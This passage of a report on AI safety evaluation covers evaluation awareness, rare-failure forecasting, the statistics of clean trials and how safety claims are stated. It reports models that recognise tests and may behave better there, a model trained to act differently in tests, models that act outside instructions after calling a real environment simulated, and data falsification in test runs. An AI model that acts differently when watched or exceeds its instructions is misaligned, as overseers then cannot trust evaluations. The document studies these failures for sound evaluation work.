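Researchers also count how often a model mentions a possible test without being asked, or look inside the network for signs that it recognises one. Li and colleagues summarise the 2025 results given below.

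| Year | Model | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | nine models | AUROC when asked to classify transcripts | up to 0.83 overall, 0.95 for agent tasks |
| 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | mentions a test during tests for scheming | up to a third of runs |
| 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | mentions a test, from early to late in training | 20% rising to 80% |
| 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | mentions a test in Apollo's tests, at maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |
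| 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | internal signs that recognition shaped a choice | 43% of transcripts |

The last figure comes from Anthropic's own audit. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) compares it with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema argues that Anthropic reports how often a model recognizes that it is being tested but gives little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

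Counting how often a model mentions being tested can miss much of its evaluation awareness. Anthropic said that Mythos 5's evaluation awareness was significant and "not always verbalized". *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of six models could tell test prompts from real ones in all six, with an AUROC above 0.7. This shows that the models' internal activity contains this information, but not that the models act on it.

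Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to do so, then adjusted its internal activity to make it behave during tests as it did with real users. This shows that the problem is possible, but in a model trained to have it. The same paper cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned a test. In OpenAI's replay, Astra had 53% fewer severe flags across all tasks, and this barely changed, to 57%, after excluding every task where either model mentioned a possible test.

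These last two results concern recognition that models state openly, while Anthropic's 43% concerns internal signs that graders linked to a particular choice, so all three could be correct.

A simple calculation shows why unstated recognition matters so much. Suppose the model recognises a share $r$ of the tests, fails at rate $f_T$ in those, and fails at rate $f_R$ when it takes the situation to be real. The measured failure rate is

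$$f = r f_T + (1-r) f_R, \qquad \text{so} \qquad f_R \le \frac{f}{1-r}.$$

Apollo found that Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs. If Astra recognised half of those runs as tests and behaved perfectly in them, its failure rate in the others would be 0.34%. If it recognised 95% of them, the rate could be 3.4%, and if it recognised all of them, the result would put no limit on its failure rate outside recognised tests. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because Astra frequently stated that it was being tested and the testing period was short. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that, on another occasion, an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

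Recognizing a simulation can also make a model look worse. Astra often considered whether the UK institute's hacking environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies in it. If Astra attacks only targets it correctly identifies as fake, the 12% overstates the danger. But the institute points out that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their instructions.

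Replaying real tasks makes a test harder to recognize. When OpenAI asked Sol to pick the real trajectory from a pair, Sol chose Astra's replay 42.6% of the time. A rate of 50% would mean Sol could not tell them apart. Still, in 9.6% of replays Astra mentioned that it might be in a test, compared with 0.76% for the mix of models in the original conversations.

### Estimating failures too rare to see

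A test with no failures still gives information about how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures a query's "elicitation probability", the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour. A model might refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times out of 10,000, so one sample would almost certainly look safe.

Let $p_n$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. The researchers convert it to a score and assume that, for the most dangerous queries, the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of $n$:

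$$\psi_n = -\ln(-\ln p_n), \qquad -\ln n = a\,\psi_n + b.$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger $n$. Along this line, $\log p_n$ shrinks by the same factor each time $n$ grows tenfold.

For instance, suppose the elicitation probability is above $10^{-6}$ for one query in 100 and above $10^{-4}$ for one in 1,000. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the forecast assumes that it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold drop in frequency.

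| Number of queries $n$ | Exponent | Forecast for the most dangerous query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, and the predicted probability was off by 0.05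 on average.

The method assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test, and that users don't adapt their requests to the model's answers. It also assumes that the ten highest scores already show how the most dangerous queries behave. The experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries. Applying the method to agents would take a lot of computation, because measuring each elicitation probability could require many complete runs of the same task.

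### Ten thousand clean trials and a million uses a day

Suppose an agent completes 10,000 test tasks without a failure, and customers then give it a million tasks a day. If the test tasks are independent and resemble real use, the 3/n rule puts the failure rate below 0.03% with 95% confidence, which still allows up to 300 failures a day.

| True failure rate | Chance that all 10,000 trials are clean | Expected failures per day |
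|---|---|---|
| 3 in 10,000 | 5% | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 1 |

The test can barely distinguish the last two rows. It would take three million clean trials to show with 95% confidence that the agent fails less than once a day on average. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula for software with no other evidence in its favour, the probability that the agent gets through its first day without a failure is $10{,}000/1{,}010{,}000$, or about 1%.

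Weaker assumptions raise the limit. If the trials consist of 100 scenarios run 100 times each, with the correlation of 0.1 used earlier, the limit rises to roughly 3,300 failures a day. If the trials are independent but the model recognises 90% of them as tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 1,000 trials are evidence about real use, and the limit is 3,000 a day.

The forecasting method could narrow the estimate, since a million tasks is only 100 times the size of the test. After ten days, though, the agent would have handled ten million tasks, and the forecast would be at the limit of the range that Jones and colleagues checked. Whether any of these numbers is acceptable depends on the kind of failure, because 300 deleted customer databases a day would do far more harm than 300 badly worded emails.

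### What a safety claim should state

"The agent is safe" leaves out everything a reader needs to judge it. OpenAI's replay can support a claim with all the necessary parts:

| Part of the claim | For the replayed coding tasks |
|---|---|
| Property | the final turn contains no misbehaviour at severity level 3 or higher |
| Conditions | past coding tasks from inside OpenAI, the production system prompt, simulated tools |
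| Method | 54,218 replays, graded by an automated monitor that reads the model's reasoning |
| Remaining failure rate | 0.063%, with a 95% range of about 0.04% to 0.09% if flags are independent, plus any failures the monitor missed |
| What would void it | a new model, system prompt or set of tools, a different mix of tasks, or evidence that the model behaves differently because it recognises replays |

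A safety claim needs to state the property tested as carefully as it states the number measured. In *AI and Elections*, the organisation States United found no verifiable factual errors in its second round of voter questions to Google AI and ChatGPT. Many of the accurate answers were still incomplete, for example because they did not direct voters to official sources, so it would have been false to claim that the systems gave voters what they needed.

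In the first round of the same study, the error rates were 6.9% for Google AI and 8.2% for ChatGPT, so a claim based on either round could soon have been out of date. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic had also recently changed Claude's default instructions for handling requests for voting advice. Any claim about how Claude answers such requests would need new tests after that change.
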